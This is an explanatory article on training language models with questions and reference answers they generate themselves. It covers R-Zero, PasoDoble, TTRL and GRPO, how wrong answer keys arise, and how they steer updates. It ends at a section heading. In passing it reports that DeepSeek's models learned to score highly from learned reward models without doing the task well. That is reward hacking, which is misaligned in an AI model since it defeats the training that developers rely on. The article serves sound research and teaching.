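# Wrong reference answers in self-generated training data, and how reward design limits their harm

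## How does a model train on questions and answers it wrote itself?

A language model first learns to predict a very large body of text, and developers then train it further for particular uses. For mathematics and programming, this later training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several responses to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The scoring needs an answer key, which people at first supplied, mostly by collecting problems with known solutions. Since 2025, several research groups have had the model write the questions, and in many cases the answer key too.

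An *item* is a training question together with its answer. Training scores responses against this answer, called the item's *reference answer*. A reference answer that a model wrote or chose may be wrong, in which case training rewards wrong solutions.

### Rewarding a match

The usual form of this training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name introduced in *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. "Verifiable" means that a fixed rule sets the reward, whereas older methods used a second model trained to imitate human ratings. In mathematics, the rule compares the model's final answer with the reference answer. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI had its model put the final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a simple program could find it and check it. In the plainest version, a match earns 1 and anything else earns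 0. The reasoning before the final answer does not affect this score, so a response that reaches the right number by a bad argument earns 1, while a careful argument with a slip in the last line earns 0.

This method is crude, but it works well. The average accuracy of DeepSeek's model on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The company avoided learned scoring models for reasoning tasks because, in long training runs, its models had learned to get high scores from them without doing the task well.

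A reward has to become a change in the model. Most of the work on self-generated items does this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model produces a group of sampled responses, called *rollouts*: 64 per question in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. Each rollout then receives an *advantage*, a number that fixes how strongly the training reinforces it (if positive) or discourages it (if negative):

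advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout gets the same advantage, so a positive advantage makes the whole response more likely, including the reasoning. Earlier methods trained a second large network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory that network would need. The full method also limits how far one update can move the model.

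Suppose a model produces a group of eight rollouts for the question "How many positive divisors does 72 have?", whose correct reference answer is 12. Five rollouts end in 12 and receive a reward of 1, and three end in something else and receive 0. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. The normalized reward is (1 − 0.625) / 0.484, or about +0.77, for each right rollout and (0 − 0.625) / 0.484, or about −1.29, for each wrong one. The update makes the five right rollouts more likely and the three wrong ones less likely. The positive and negative values cancel, since five times 0.77 and three times 1.29 both come to about 3.87.

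Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives the general rule for rewards of 1 and 0. If p is the share of rollouts that earn a 1, each of those has advantage √((1 − p)/p) and each of the others has −√(p/(1 − p)). The rarer outcome gets the advantage of larger magnitude. With one success in eight, the success receives +2.65 and each failure −0.38. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the item contributes nothing (implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero).

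### Why developers want items without human authors

The training therefore needs a steady supply of questions that the model answers correctly some of the time, and these cost money. For a Q&A published by the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at the companies that sell them training tasks. Several put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task, and one founder said the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while scaling. Those prices are for elaborate tasks, such as operating a simulated spreadsheet, and a mathematics question with a numerical answer is much easier to produce. But any fixed collection gets used up as the model improves. One suggestion from the interviews was to discard a task once the model succeeds on it about 70% of the time and move on to harder ones.

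*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also argues that expert labelling scales badly and that, in the longer run, a system that had passed human ability might have little left to learn from tasks people can write. *J-Zero* (2026) opens with a similar argument. The claim about superhuman systems is a forecast, but the cost of expert labelling is already a problem and would be reason enough to look for a cheaper source of items.

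A *proposer* writes questions, and a *solver* answers them and learns from the resulting rewards. Papers also call the proposer a Challenger or Questioner and the solver a Reasoner. One network can play both roles under different prompts, as in *Absolute Zero*, or each role can have its own copy of the same base model. The proposer usually learns too, from a reward that depends on how hard its questions are for the solver, so the questions can get harder as the solver improves.

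### Where the reference answer comes from

Each question a model writes needs a reference answer, and some systems get it from outside the model. In *Absolute Zero*, the proposer writes a short program and an input for it, a Python interpreter runs the program, and the output becomes the reference answer to the question of what the program returns. *Learning What to Practice* (2026), in its survey of earlier systems, also lists SPICE, which generates both questions and reference answers from documents. An interpreter reliably shows what a program returns, but it can help with a word problem only if a person or model first translates the problem correctly into code. For ordinary mathematics questions, many systems therefore take the answer from the model itself, in one of two ways.

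The first is a *proposer-written answer*, which the proposer supplies along with the question. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system of this type called PasoDoble. Its proposer receives a passage from a large collection of mathematical text and writes question-answer pairs from it. Given a passage on counting divisors, it might write the question about 72 and attach the answer 12. The solver then makes several attempts, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the proposer's and 0 otherwise.

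The other is a *majority-vote answer*, which many papers call a pseudo-label. The solver answers the question several times, and its most common answer becomes the reference answer. *TTRL* (2025) applied this method to existing test questions and withheld their answers from training. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) applied it to questions that a proposer wrote. One of the proposer's early questions was 563 + 247 − 189, and the solver sampled four responses per question. If three responses end in 621 and one ends in 611, then 621, which is correct, becomes the reference answer. The three responses get a reward of 1 and the fourth gets 0.

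Chen and colleagues considered proposer-written answers for arithmetic but rejected them because the proposer and the solver in most such systems start from the same model (in theirs, the two share weights), so there is no particular reason to believe one over the other. Zhang and colleagues accept this premise and add that a proposer reliable on hard questions would have to be stronger than the solver, which they call unrealistic when both begin as the same base model. Their remedy is the passages of mathematical text, which in their experiments raised benchmark scores only for the models with 1.5 billion parameters or more. Those results are some evidence of how useful the items were, but little evidence of how many answers were correct.

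Voting has a different weakness, which is that it can't correct a mistake most of the rollouts share. It removes only occasional mistakes, such as one that appears in one rollout of ten and is outvoted by the other nine. Shared mistakes survive because all the rollouts come from the same model.

### Pass rate and agreement rate

Both kinds of system count how many rollouts match the reference answer, and the two counts look alike on paper. They are different quantities.

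The *pass rate* is the share of the solver's rollouts that match a proposer-written answer. The *agreement rate* is the share of the solver's rollouts that match their own majority-vote answer. Suppose that the eight rollouts on the divisors of 72 end in 12 five times, in 10 twice and in 9 once. The agreement rate is 5/8, whatever the proposer wrote. The pass rate depends on what the proposer wrote:

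| Proposer-written answer | Pass rate | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| 10 (wrong) | 2/8 | 5/8 |
| 18 (wrong) | 0 | 5/8 |

A pass rate is the share of the solver's answers that match the proposer's, so it can be zero. An agreement rate is the share of the solver's rollouts that give its most common answer, so it is always above zero. With eight rollouts, the lowest possible agreement rate is 1/8, when all eight answers differ. Chen and colleagues treat that case as the sign that a question is too hard.

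The pass rate equals the solver's accuracy only if the proposer's answer is correct, and the agreement rate equals it only if the winning answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues call the pass rate the "passing rate", but several papers that use voting call the agreement rate an accuracy, even though voting doesn't check whether the winning answer is correct.

### One round of R-Zero

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the system that later researchers most often build on or dispute. It starts from a single base model, with no questions or answers, and uses majority-vote answers. Training alternates between two copies of the model, one as the proposer and the other as the solver.

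Each round begins by training the proposer, which is prompted to write a new competition-style mathematics problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The solver stays frozen while it answers each question ten times. The proposer's reward is highest when about half of the ten answers agree, and it is reduced for questions that resemble others in the batch. After at most five updates, the proposer is frozen and generates 8,000 questions.

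The solver then answers every question ten times, for 80,000 responses in total, and the most common answer to each question becomes its reference answer. The proposer is also prompted to write a final answer, but the procedure never uses it as the reference answer. The solver's "empirical accuracy", as Huang and colleagues call it, is the share of its ten answers that match the reference answer. This measures only agreement, so a solver that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an empirical accuracy of 100%.

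A filter then keeps only the items on which three to seven of the ten responses match the answer that won the vote. Suppose six of the ten responses to a geometry problem give 84 as the final answer and the other four give various other answers. The reference answer is 84, the agreement rate is 0.6, and the item goes into the training set. If nine had given 84, the filter would have dropped the item as too easy.

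Finally, the solver trains on the remaining questions for up to 15 updates. It produces five new rollouts for each question, and each rollout gets a reward of 1 if it matches the stored reference answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages, as in the example with 72. The improved solver and the current proposer go into the next round. The main results are measured after three rounds, or 45 solver updates.

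Huang and colleagues report that R-Zero improved Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, by 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks. The base model averages 42.57 over seven benchmarks, but the paper's tables give two different scores for the trained model. One gives 49.07, which fits the reported gain, and the main table gives 49.93. Either way, the improvement is large for a procedure that used no outside questions. Part of it does not require a trained proposer, since a solver trained on questions from an untrained one reached 45.01. The same base model trained on human-labelled data averages about 50.6 on these benchmarks, less than a point above the main table's figure for R-Zero.

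A model can learn a good deal from an answer key it made up, even though nobody has checked the key. The reward program only compares two strings, so it can't distinguish a correct reference answer from a common mistake. A sample exchange from Chen and colleagues shows how easily a mistake could get in. Their proposer asked for 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which is about 235.69. The response rounded 384 ÷ 104 down to 3 and ended with 235. If most of the solver's four samples did the same, 235 would become the reference answer, and a rollout that did the division correctly would earn 0. Wrong reference answers are common. Human evaluators checked 500 generated questions for *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) and found that 24% of the majority-vote answers were wrong. In R-Zero, the share of correct reference answers fell from one round to the next.

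## How do wrong reference answers get in, and how common are they?

The simplest way a wrong reference answer gets in is through a mistake by the proposer. Suppose it asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3. There are 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3, so a proposer that just adds them writes 83. That sum counts the 16 multiples of 6 twice, and the correct answer is 67. The question is valid, but with 83 as the reference answer, a rollout that ends in 67 earns 0 and one that repeats the mistake earns 1.

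### Why the proposer may not know the answer to its own question

A proposer that starts from the same base model as the solver has no advantage over it in solving problems. Suppose the model gets a certain kind of counting problem right 30% of the time. If the proposer works out its answer the way the solver would, that answer will also be right about 30% of the time. The proposer would do much better on easy questions, but systems like PasoDoble reward it more for questions that the solver often gets wrong, and it would often get those wrong too.

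This argument assumes that writing an item is as hard as solving it, but writing is sometimes easier. A proposer could pick the primes 37 and 53, multiply them, and ask for the prime factors of 1,961. Multiplying is much easier than factoring, so the reference answer would be correct even if the model couldn't factor the number. A document can give the proposer a similar advantage. In *WIST* (2026), one model both writes and solves questions drawn from web documents, but it sees the document only while writing the question and answer.

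PasoDoble's passages of mathematical text are meant to help in the same way. At the checkpoints Zhang and colleagues examined after training began, the proposer had copied 40% to 49% of its questions directly from the passage, and most of the others combined the passage with the model's own knowledge. A copied question comes with a correct answer only if the passage contains one or the model can work it out. About a third of the passages state a problem, and many of those come from homework assignments or problem sets, which may not include solutions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their smallest models did worse with the passages because those models couldn't interpret the material and so wrote wrong answers.

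Voting removes scattered mistakes but not shared ones, which can win without a majority. If 30% of the attempts are right and 40% make the same mistake, the mistake usually wins, and taking more samples makes that more likely.

For example, one question in *Learning What to Practice* asks for the sum of all real solutions of √(x + 6) = x. Squaring both sides gives x² = x + 6, which has the solutions 3 and −2. A response from an early round added them and answered 1. But −2 doesn't satisfy the original equation, because √(−2 + 6) is 2, not −2, so the correct answer is 3. If most rollouts make the same mistake, 1 becomes the reference answer.

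### Questions that have no correct answer

Many generated questions are themselves flawed. "What is the area of a triangle with sides 5 and 8?" lacks a condition, since the area depends on the angle between the sides. "Ana draws a card from a standard deck twice. What is the probability that both are aces?" is ambiguous because the answer is 1/169 if she puts the first card back and 1/221 if she doesn't.

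Contradictory questions are harder to spot, because the algebra may still produce an answer. Suppose a question asks for the diagonal of a rectangle with perimeter 20 and area 30. No such rectangle exists, since a rectangle with perimeter 20 has an area of at most 25. But the two sides would add up to 10 and their product would be 30, so the square of the diagonal comes out as 10² − 2 × 30 = 40, and the diagonal as √40. A solver that never checks whether the rectangle exists could return √40 every time, and the vote would be unanimous.

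Li, Huang and colleagues looked for such defects in R-Zero's output in *Questioning the Questions* (2026). They took questions from the solver's training sets over five rounds and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol try to solve each one and decide whether it was valid. Of the 2,240 questions in their final collection, 1,317 were invalid. Contradictions made up 28.9% of the invalid ones, questions with no solution 27.5%, ambiguous questions 23.9% and questions with missing information 13.7%. Most of the rest were garbled or badly formed.

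The problem also got worse with training. In samples of 200 unfiltered questions per round, the valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Of the fifth-round questions that passed R-Zero's filter, only 27.64% were valid. The filter keeps questions with a split vote, and an ambiguous question can split the vote between two readings. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to improve quality because they thought a bad question would often produce very low agreement.

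Each of these questions still gets a reference answer, because the program picks the answer with the most votes and breaks any ties. However, the annotation instructions required GPT-5.6-Sol to accept only self-contained questions with a single gradable answer, and a more lenient judge might accept the question about the aces.

### Correct responses that earn nothing

Some questions have several correct answers, but the item stores only one. For example, "Find a prime number p for which p + 2 is also prime" can be answered with 3, 5, 11 and many other primes. If the reference answer is 5, a rollout that ends in 11 earns 0 even though both answers are correct.

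Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found incomplete answer keys while checking a set of mathematics problems from an earlier experiment. The earlier researchers had wanted wrong reference answers, so they had collected a model's answers that didn't match the original key. Zhu and Kang first checked 20 of these supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were correct. They then had GPT-5 Pro search for every correct answer to each problem, and found that the original key was incomplete for 9.0% of the problems. The rate for ordinary problems is probably lower, since this set contained only problems on which a model and the key had disagreed.

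The program that compares answers can fail too. If the reference answer is 1/2 and a rollout ends in 0.5, a program that compares the two as text will report a mismatch. This is a checking error, because the reference answer is correct but the reward is wrong. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of correct answers written in a different but equivalent form. In another study they cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. This kind of checker seems to accept wrong answers less often than it rejects correct ones, although the same audit found one program that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

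Checking errors are worth separating from wrong reference answers because the remedies differ. Programming the checker to treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal fixes that error for every item at once, whereas correcting a wrong reference answer means solving that particular problem. Zhu and Kang therefore call checking errors "often fixable engineering issues" and treat wrong answer keys as the lasting difficulty.

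In a voting system, however, a checking error can cause a wrong reference answer. Suppose the correct answer is one half, and three of ten rollouts end in 1/2, three in 0.5 and four in 2. Six rollouts are right, but a program that compares answers as text counts 1/2 and 0.5 separately and picks 2. *AERO* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026), another system that writes its own questions, guards against this by having a language model decide which answers are equivalent before counting the votes.

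### Measuring label accuracy in R-Zero

*Label accuracy* is the share of reference answers that are correct. Measuring it requires comparing them with answers from a better source, which for thousands of new questions is usually a stronger model acting as the judge.

Huang and colleagues measured R-Zero's label accuracy twice with Qwen3-4B-Base. In one measurement, they sampled 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct. In the other, they sampled 500 questions, used Google's Gemini as the judge and included a fourth round, which ended after 60 solver updates.

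| Solver updates | Label accuracy, GPT-4o as judge | Label accuracy, Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 79% | 71.0% |
| 30 | 69% | 56.2% |
| 45 | 63% | 48.8% |
| 60 | not measured | 42.2% |

Both columns fall steadily, but by step 45 they are 14 points apart. With samples of a few hundred questions, chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap. Either the judges disagree about many answers or the samples contain different kinds of questions, and the published figures don't show which. Combining the columns into a single fall from 79% to 42.2% would be a mistake.

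The judge also makes mistakes. If 70% of the reference answers are correct and the judge solves 90% of the questions correctly, only about 63% of the reference answers will match the judge's, assuming the two never make the same mistake. So a judge's errors usually make label accuracy look worse than it is, and the effect grows if the judge makes more errors on harder questions. But accuracy can look better than it is when the judge repeats the solver's mistake. On the impossible rectangle, for example, a judge that answers √40 would confirm the solver's √40. This may help explain why GPT-4o confirmed 79% of the first-round answers when GPT-5.6-Sol accepted only 76.5% of first-round questions as valid, though the two studies used separate runs.

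*Code2Math* (2026), in which models rewrote existing competition problems to make them harder, provides some evidence on how often judges err. People and GPT-5.2, a later model than GPT-4o, agreed on whether a solver's answer was correct in 1,134 of 1,226 cases, or about 92%. People also confirmed 126 of the 127 problems that GPT-5.2 had judged valid, but this doesn't measure how many valid problems it would reject. A judge that errs in 8% of cases could shift a column of the table by several points. It could hardly produce a fall from 71.0% to 42.2% unless it became much less reliable on the later questions.

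Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to harder questions. As evidence, they report that the solver from the end of round one answered 59.0% of the first-round questions correctly but only 47.0% of the third-round ones. But that solver had just trained on first-round questions, so practice may explain some of the gap. The base model, which had trained on none of the questions, scored 48.0%, 52.5% and 44.0% on the three sets. With 200 questions in each set, those scores are weak evidence of rising difficulty. The growing share of invalid questions that Li and colleagues found probably explains another large part of the fall.

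Model size made surprisingly little difference to label accuracy. By step 60 it was 44.0% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 45.2% for one with 1.7 billion, close to the 42.2% for the model with 4 billion. A stronger solver should vote more accurately on the same questions, but it also gets harder ones, because the proposer is rewarded for questions that split that solver's votes.

### The same decline in later systems

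Newer measurements of voting systems show similar declines. Gao and colleagues used answers from DeepSeek-R1 to check the majority-vote answers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions from their own system. Label accuracy fell from 70.00% in the first round to 35.06% in the fifth. They also tried having the model solve each problem again after being told that its previous solutions were wrong. Answers chosen this way were more accurate from the start, but their accuracy also fell, from 72.27% to 50.91%.

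*Learning What to Practice* has the most trustworthy reference answers of this group. A stronger model, Qwen3.8-Max, proposed answers to 200 questions per round, and people checked every answer and corrected the mistakes. In a version of the system close to R-Zero, label accuracy fell from 83% to 65% over five rounds. The full system, which steers the proposer toward the solver's past mistakes and filters items more strictly, reached 75% on the same fifth-round questions. These figures come from the solver's votes after each round's training, so they don't exactly measure the accuracy of the labels it trained on. Still, they show the decline without relying on a model as the judge.

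Li and colleagues ran R-Zero for ten rounds, much longer than its designers did, and measured label accuracy only on valid questions. By the tenth round, accuracy was 2.06%, or about two correct answers among roughly a hundred valid questions in the sample. Their own system, R-Quest, trains the solver to reject invalid questions. At least 94.5% of the questions were valid in its later rounds, but only 54.69% of the majority-vote answers to valid questions were correct in round ten.

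### Why PasoDoble's answers improved

In PasoDoble, where the proposer writes the answers, the trend is the opposite. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 question-answer pairs from each of several checkpoints of a 1.7-billion-parameter model and compared the proposer's answers with those of GPT-5 mini. The share that matched rose from 50% at the start to 58.72% after 200 training steps. With samples this small, a nine-point difference between two checkpoints could be chance, although Zhang and colleagues describe a clear upward trend over the whole period. The figures cover all the pairs the proposer wrote, including many that PasoDoble later discards because the solver rarely or never matches their answers. R-Zero's 79% covers only questions that had already passed a filter, so the direction of change can be compared between the two papers but the percentages can't.

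The directions differ mainly because different models supply the answers. In R-Zero, the solver supplies them by voting. The solver improves, but each round trains the proposer against the improved solver, so the votes stay divided while the questions get harder or stop making sense. In PasoDoble, the proposer writes the answers, and training improves it, partly because it gets no reward for an item whose answer the solver hardly ever matches. The proposer also keeps working from the same collection of texts, which may stop its questions from drifting as far as R-Zero's.

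If label accuracy falls because the questions change, it should rise when they stay the same. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model labelled the same pool of existing questions over three rounds of training instead of writing new ones, and its label accuracy on the pool rose steadily as it improved.

### Errors in human-made sets

Human-made answer keys also contain errors, sometimes many. Zhu and Kang examined a random sample of 600 training items from BIRD, a widely used dataset for translating plain-language questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. One author proposed a correction for each faulty item and another checked it, and they repeated this until the item passed. They corrected 372 of the 600 items, or 62%. They also inspected and accepted a separate set of corrections to BIRD's evaluation items, which had changed 161 of 498.

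On these figures, the human-made key for BIRD was less accurate than R-Zero's was in its early rounds. But this kind of item is unusually error-prone, since the question is often ambiguous and the correct query depends on details of the particular database. Gupta and Joshi cite lower error rates elsewhere, about 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval (a set of programming problems) and about 20% for the labels in PRM800K (human judgments on individual steps of mathematical solutions).

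People who write hard questions make the same sorts of mistakes as a proposer. Contributors to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) wrote questions meant to defeat current models, and several found an error in their own question only when they had to write out the full solution. Others corrected questions or answers after reading the models' replies or discussing them with fellow contributors. This kind of review is slow, but the corrections last. R-Zero generates 8,000 new questions in every round, so anyone checking its answers by hand would have to start again each time.

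## What does one wrong reference answer do to a policy update?

Suppose a proposer asks how many positive divisors 72 has and computes the reference answer itself. The correct factorization, 2³ × 3², gives 4 × 3 = 12 divisors, but the proposer writes 2⁴ × 3², which is 144, and gets 5 × 3 = 15. The solver then produces eight rollouts, and each one that ends in 15 earns a reward of 1. The effect on the solver depends mostly on how many of the eight end in 15.

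### When no rollout ends in 15

If the solver never repeats the proposer's mistake, all eight rollouts earn 0, even those that end in 12. Every advantage is then zero, so the solver learns nothing from the rollouts and the computation spent on them is wasted.

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong reference answer *inactive* if the solver has no chance of producing it and *active* if it has some chance. The distinction doesn't arise in ordinary supervised classification, where every wrong label affects the model.

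Taken literally, the definition counts almost every answer as active, because a language model gives nearly every string at least a tiny probability. In practice, the answer's frequency matters. If the solver gives 15 as its final answer in 1% of attempts, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no 15. At 5%, about 66% contain none. An answer can also become active later if training on other items makes the mistake more common.

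In their experiments, Yang and colleagues created inactive errors by replacing correct answers with strings the model was unlikely to output. They couldn't prepare active errors in advance, because a chosen wrong answer might not appear in the rollouts. Even if the model gave each item's chosen wrong answer half the time, the chance of that answer appearing at least once in eight rollouts for all 400 items would be only about 21%. So they waited for the model to make a mistake during training and then used that mistake as the reference answer.

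A wrong majority-vote answer is almost always active, because it can only win the vote if the solver produces it. *TTRL* samples 64 responses for the vote and trains on 32 of them. *R-Zero* draws five new rollouts, but a wrong answer with an agreement rate of 0.3 would still appear in about 83% of groups. Inactive errors are mainly a problem for proposer-written answers.

### When one rollout ends in 15

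Suppose five of eight rollouts end in the answer 12, and the other three end in 15, 10 and 9. With 15 as the reference answer, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331.

| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage of each if the reference answer is 12 | Advantage of each if the reference answer is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | +0.77 | −0.38 |
| 15 | 1 | −1.29 | +2.65 |
| 10 or 9 | 2 | −1.29 | −0.38 |

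The wrong reference answer reverses the sign of the advantage for six of the eight rollouts. Every token of the response that ends in 15 gets an advantage of +2.65, including the step that factored 72 incorrectly. The update also makes the five correct solutions less likely.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact formula for the update from one group:

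update = σ × (s₊ − s₋), where σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here G is the number of rollouts, k is the number that earn a 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The term s₊ is the average direction in which to move the model's parameters to make the rewarded rollouts more likely, and s₋ is the same average for the unrewarded ones. The formula covers the first step on fresh rollouts and leaves out GRPO's limits on the size of an update. In this group, s₊ comes from a single wrong solution, while five of the seven rollouts averaged in s₋ are correct. The update therefore moves the model toward the wrong solution and away from a group of mostly correct ones.

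The error can also reinforce itself. Once 15 becomes more likely, more groups contain it, and σ rises from 0.331 with one match to 0.433 with two and 0.5 with four, then falls with more matches. If all eight rollouts end in 15, the solver is wrong every time but earns full reward, and σ is zero, so the item stops affecting training.

### How most rewards can be right when most labels are wrong

A weaker solver might scatter its answers, with two rollouts ending in 15, one in 12, and the other five in 6, 8, 9, 10 and 18. A vote would also have picked 15, so the example applies to both kinds of system.

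The two 15s wrongly get a reward of 1, and the 12 wrongly gets 0. The other five answers are wrong and get 0, as they would with the correct reference answer. So five of the eight rewards are right. *Reward accuracy* is the share of rewards that would be the same with the correct reference answer, and here it is 62.5%. If the solver had given a wrong answer other than 15 in place of the 12, reward accuracy would have been 75%.

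But the two 15s each get an advantage of +1.73 and every other rollout gets −0.58, so all of the positive advantage goes to the wrong answer. The five correctly scored rollouts only help make other wrong answers less likely.

This explains why most rewards in *TTRL* were correct even when most labels were wrong. At the start of training on the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a label accuracy of only 37% but a reward accuracy of 92%. Later in training, label accuracy rarely exceeded 50%, while reward accuracy stayed above 75%. *TTRL* calls this effect a "Lucky Hit", because a wrong response correctly gets a reward of 0 as long as it differs from the wrong label. Few responses matched a wrong label because the model's mistakes were so scattered that its most common answer made up only 16.6% of its responses.

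The 92% reward accuracy is only about 5 points higher than a program would have gotten by giving every response a 0, which would have taught the model nothing. The model solved only 12.9% of these problems before training, so a 0 would have been the correct reward about 87% of the time.

A better measure is the share of 1s that went to correct responses, which can be estimated from the published figures. Out of 100 responses, about 16.6 received a 1, about 12.9 were correct, and about 8 received the wrong reward. Wrong 1s must outnumber wrong 0s by 3.7 (16.6 minus 12.9), and together they total 8, so there were about 5.9 wrong 1s and 2.1 wrong 0s. That leaves 10.7 correct 1s out of 16.6, or nearly two-thirds. The estimate is rough because the 12.9% comes from a test with less random sampling than the training used.

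So most of the positive rewards were probably right even though most of the labels were wrong, because the winning answer was more common when it was correct. By the same estimate, it made up about 29% of responses on correctly labelled problems and only about 9% on the others. This helps explain how the model's score could rise from 12.9% to 40.2%, which reward accuracy alone does not explain.

*TR-ICRL* (2026) reports a similar gap for a method that gives the model its rewards as messages in the prompt. Voting was right 16.56% of the time on the 2024 AIME and 20.00% on the 2025 AIME, while the rewards were right 71.71% and 73.33% of the time. *TR-ICRL* presents the high reward accuracy as a reliable learning signal. But its base model scored 7.9 on the 2024 problems. If about 7.9% of the scored answers were correct, giving every answer a 0 would have been right about 92% of the time, well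 above 71.71%.

### Which way the update points

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for whether noisy rewards move a model toward correct solutions or away from them. The condition depends on the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of correct rollouts that earn a reward of 1, and the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong rollouts that earn a reward of 1. Their difference, J = TPR − FPR, is called Youden's index in statistics.

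Let w be the share of rollouts that are wrong. The mean reward is then

q = (1 − w) × TPR + w × FPR

The average reward of a correct rollout is TPR, and that of a wrong one is FPR. Subtracting the mean from each gives

correct rollouts: TPR − q = w × J

wrong rollouts: FPR − q = −(1 − w) × J

GRPO divides both by σ, so the average advantage is wJ/σ for a correct rollout and −(1 − w)J/σ for a wrong one. The gap between them is J/σ. Since σ is positive, the sign of J determines whether training favours correct or wrong rollouts.

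To turn this into a prediction about w, Rad and colleagues treat the choice between correct and wrong solutions as depending on one adjustable score. With small steps and a learning rate η, the expected change in w is

change in w = −η × (J/σ) × [w(1 − w)]²

One factor of w(1 − w) comes from how far the average update moves the score, and the other from converting the score back into a probability. The share of wrong solutions shrinks if J is above zero, grows if J is below zero, and does not change systematically if J is zero.

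They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and flipping some test results at random. With J at −0.1, the share of validation problems the model solved on the first attempt fell from about 12.8% to 0.16%. With J at zero, that share ended at 13.4%, almost where it had started.

The same calculation works for a single item:

| Item | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
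| Reference answer 15, no rollout ends in 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference answer 15, one of three wrong rollouts ends in 15 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Reference answer 15, two of seven wrong rollouts end in 15 | 0 | 2/7 | −2/7 |

A correct rollout can't match a wrong reference answer, so TPR is zero. If the answer is active, some wrong rollouts match it, so FPR is above zero and J is negative, however rare the matches are. With an incomplete key, FPR is zero because any rollout that matches the key is correct. For example, if the key lists only 5 for the question about a prime p with p + 2 also prime, J is positive as long as some rollouts give 5.

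Rad and colleagues assume that all wrong solutions are equally likely to earn a reward, but a wrong reference answer rewards only one particular mistake. The share of wrong solutions can then shrink even when J is below zero. Suppose the correct answer is 12, the reference answer is 15, and 80% of rollouts end in 10, 10% in 12 and 10% in 15. If each answer has its own adjustable score, rewarding 15 makes 10 so much less likely that the share of 12 rises slightly, although 15 gains about three times as much. This requires a wrong answer more common than the reference answer, which can't happen when a vote picks the most common answer as the reference. When 15 is the most common answer, the share of 12 always falls in this simple model.

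### What an average over items hides

Suppose a training set has ten items. Seven have correct reference answers, with a J of 1, and three are like the item with one 15 among eight rollouts, with a J of −1/3. The average J is 0.6, even though the rewards on three items favour a mistake every time the solver makes it. Flipping 20% of all rewards at random would also give a J of 0.6, but on every item, so the rewards would still favour correct solutions on each one, only more weakly.

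The *TTRL* figures show the same thing. By the rough estimate above, about 83% of correct responses and 7% of wrong ones received a reward of 1, which puts J for the whole set near 0.77. Yet 63% of the problems had wrong labels, and J was below zero on every one of those for which the model produced any correct responses.

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) let the error rates differ between questions and find that the same quantity J scales the learning signal for each question. They prove that training keeps the model's accuracy on a question above its starting level if J is positive for that question, so the guarantee does not cover questions with an active wrong answer.

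The guarantee for noise-free rewards can even work against the solver when the reference answer is wrong. Mroueh proved that training with an idealized version of GRPO ends with a higher probability of success than the starting model had, where success means earning a reward of 1. Gupta and Joshi point out that the proof holds for any reward of 1 or 0, so GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts. If the reference answer is 15, the proof implies that 15 becomes more likely.

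An item can point the wrong way without the whole training run doing so, because all the items update the same model. Practice on six correctly labelled divisor problems may teach the solver to factor carefully, and that would help it with 72 despite the wrong reference answer. Yang and colleagues turn this idea into a threshold. In their analysis, correct answers gain ground even on wrongly labelled items if the share of such items is below

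γC / (γC + N)

C is the average size of the advantages on correctly labelled items, and N is the average size on wrongly labelled items. γ measures how much an update toward the correct answer on one item also favours the correct answer on another. If C and N are equal and γ is 0.5, the threshold is one-third.

The result also assumes that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong reference answer. This holds when five rollouts end in 12 and one in 15, but not when one ends in 12 and two in 15. It generally doesn't hold when a majority vote picks the wrong answer, since that answer usually won by being more common than the correct one. The theorem is therefore more reassuring about a proposer's isolated errors than about wrong answers chosen by majority vote.

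### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

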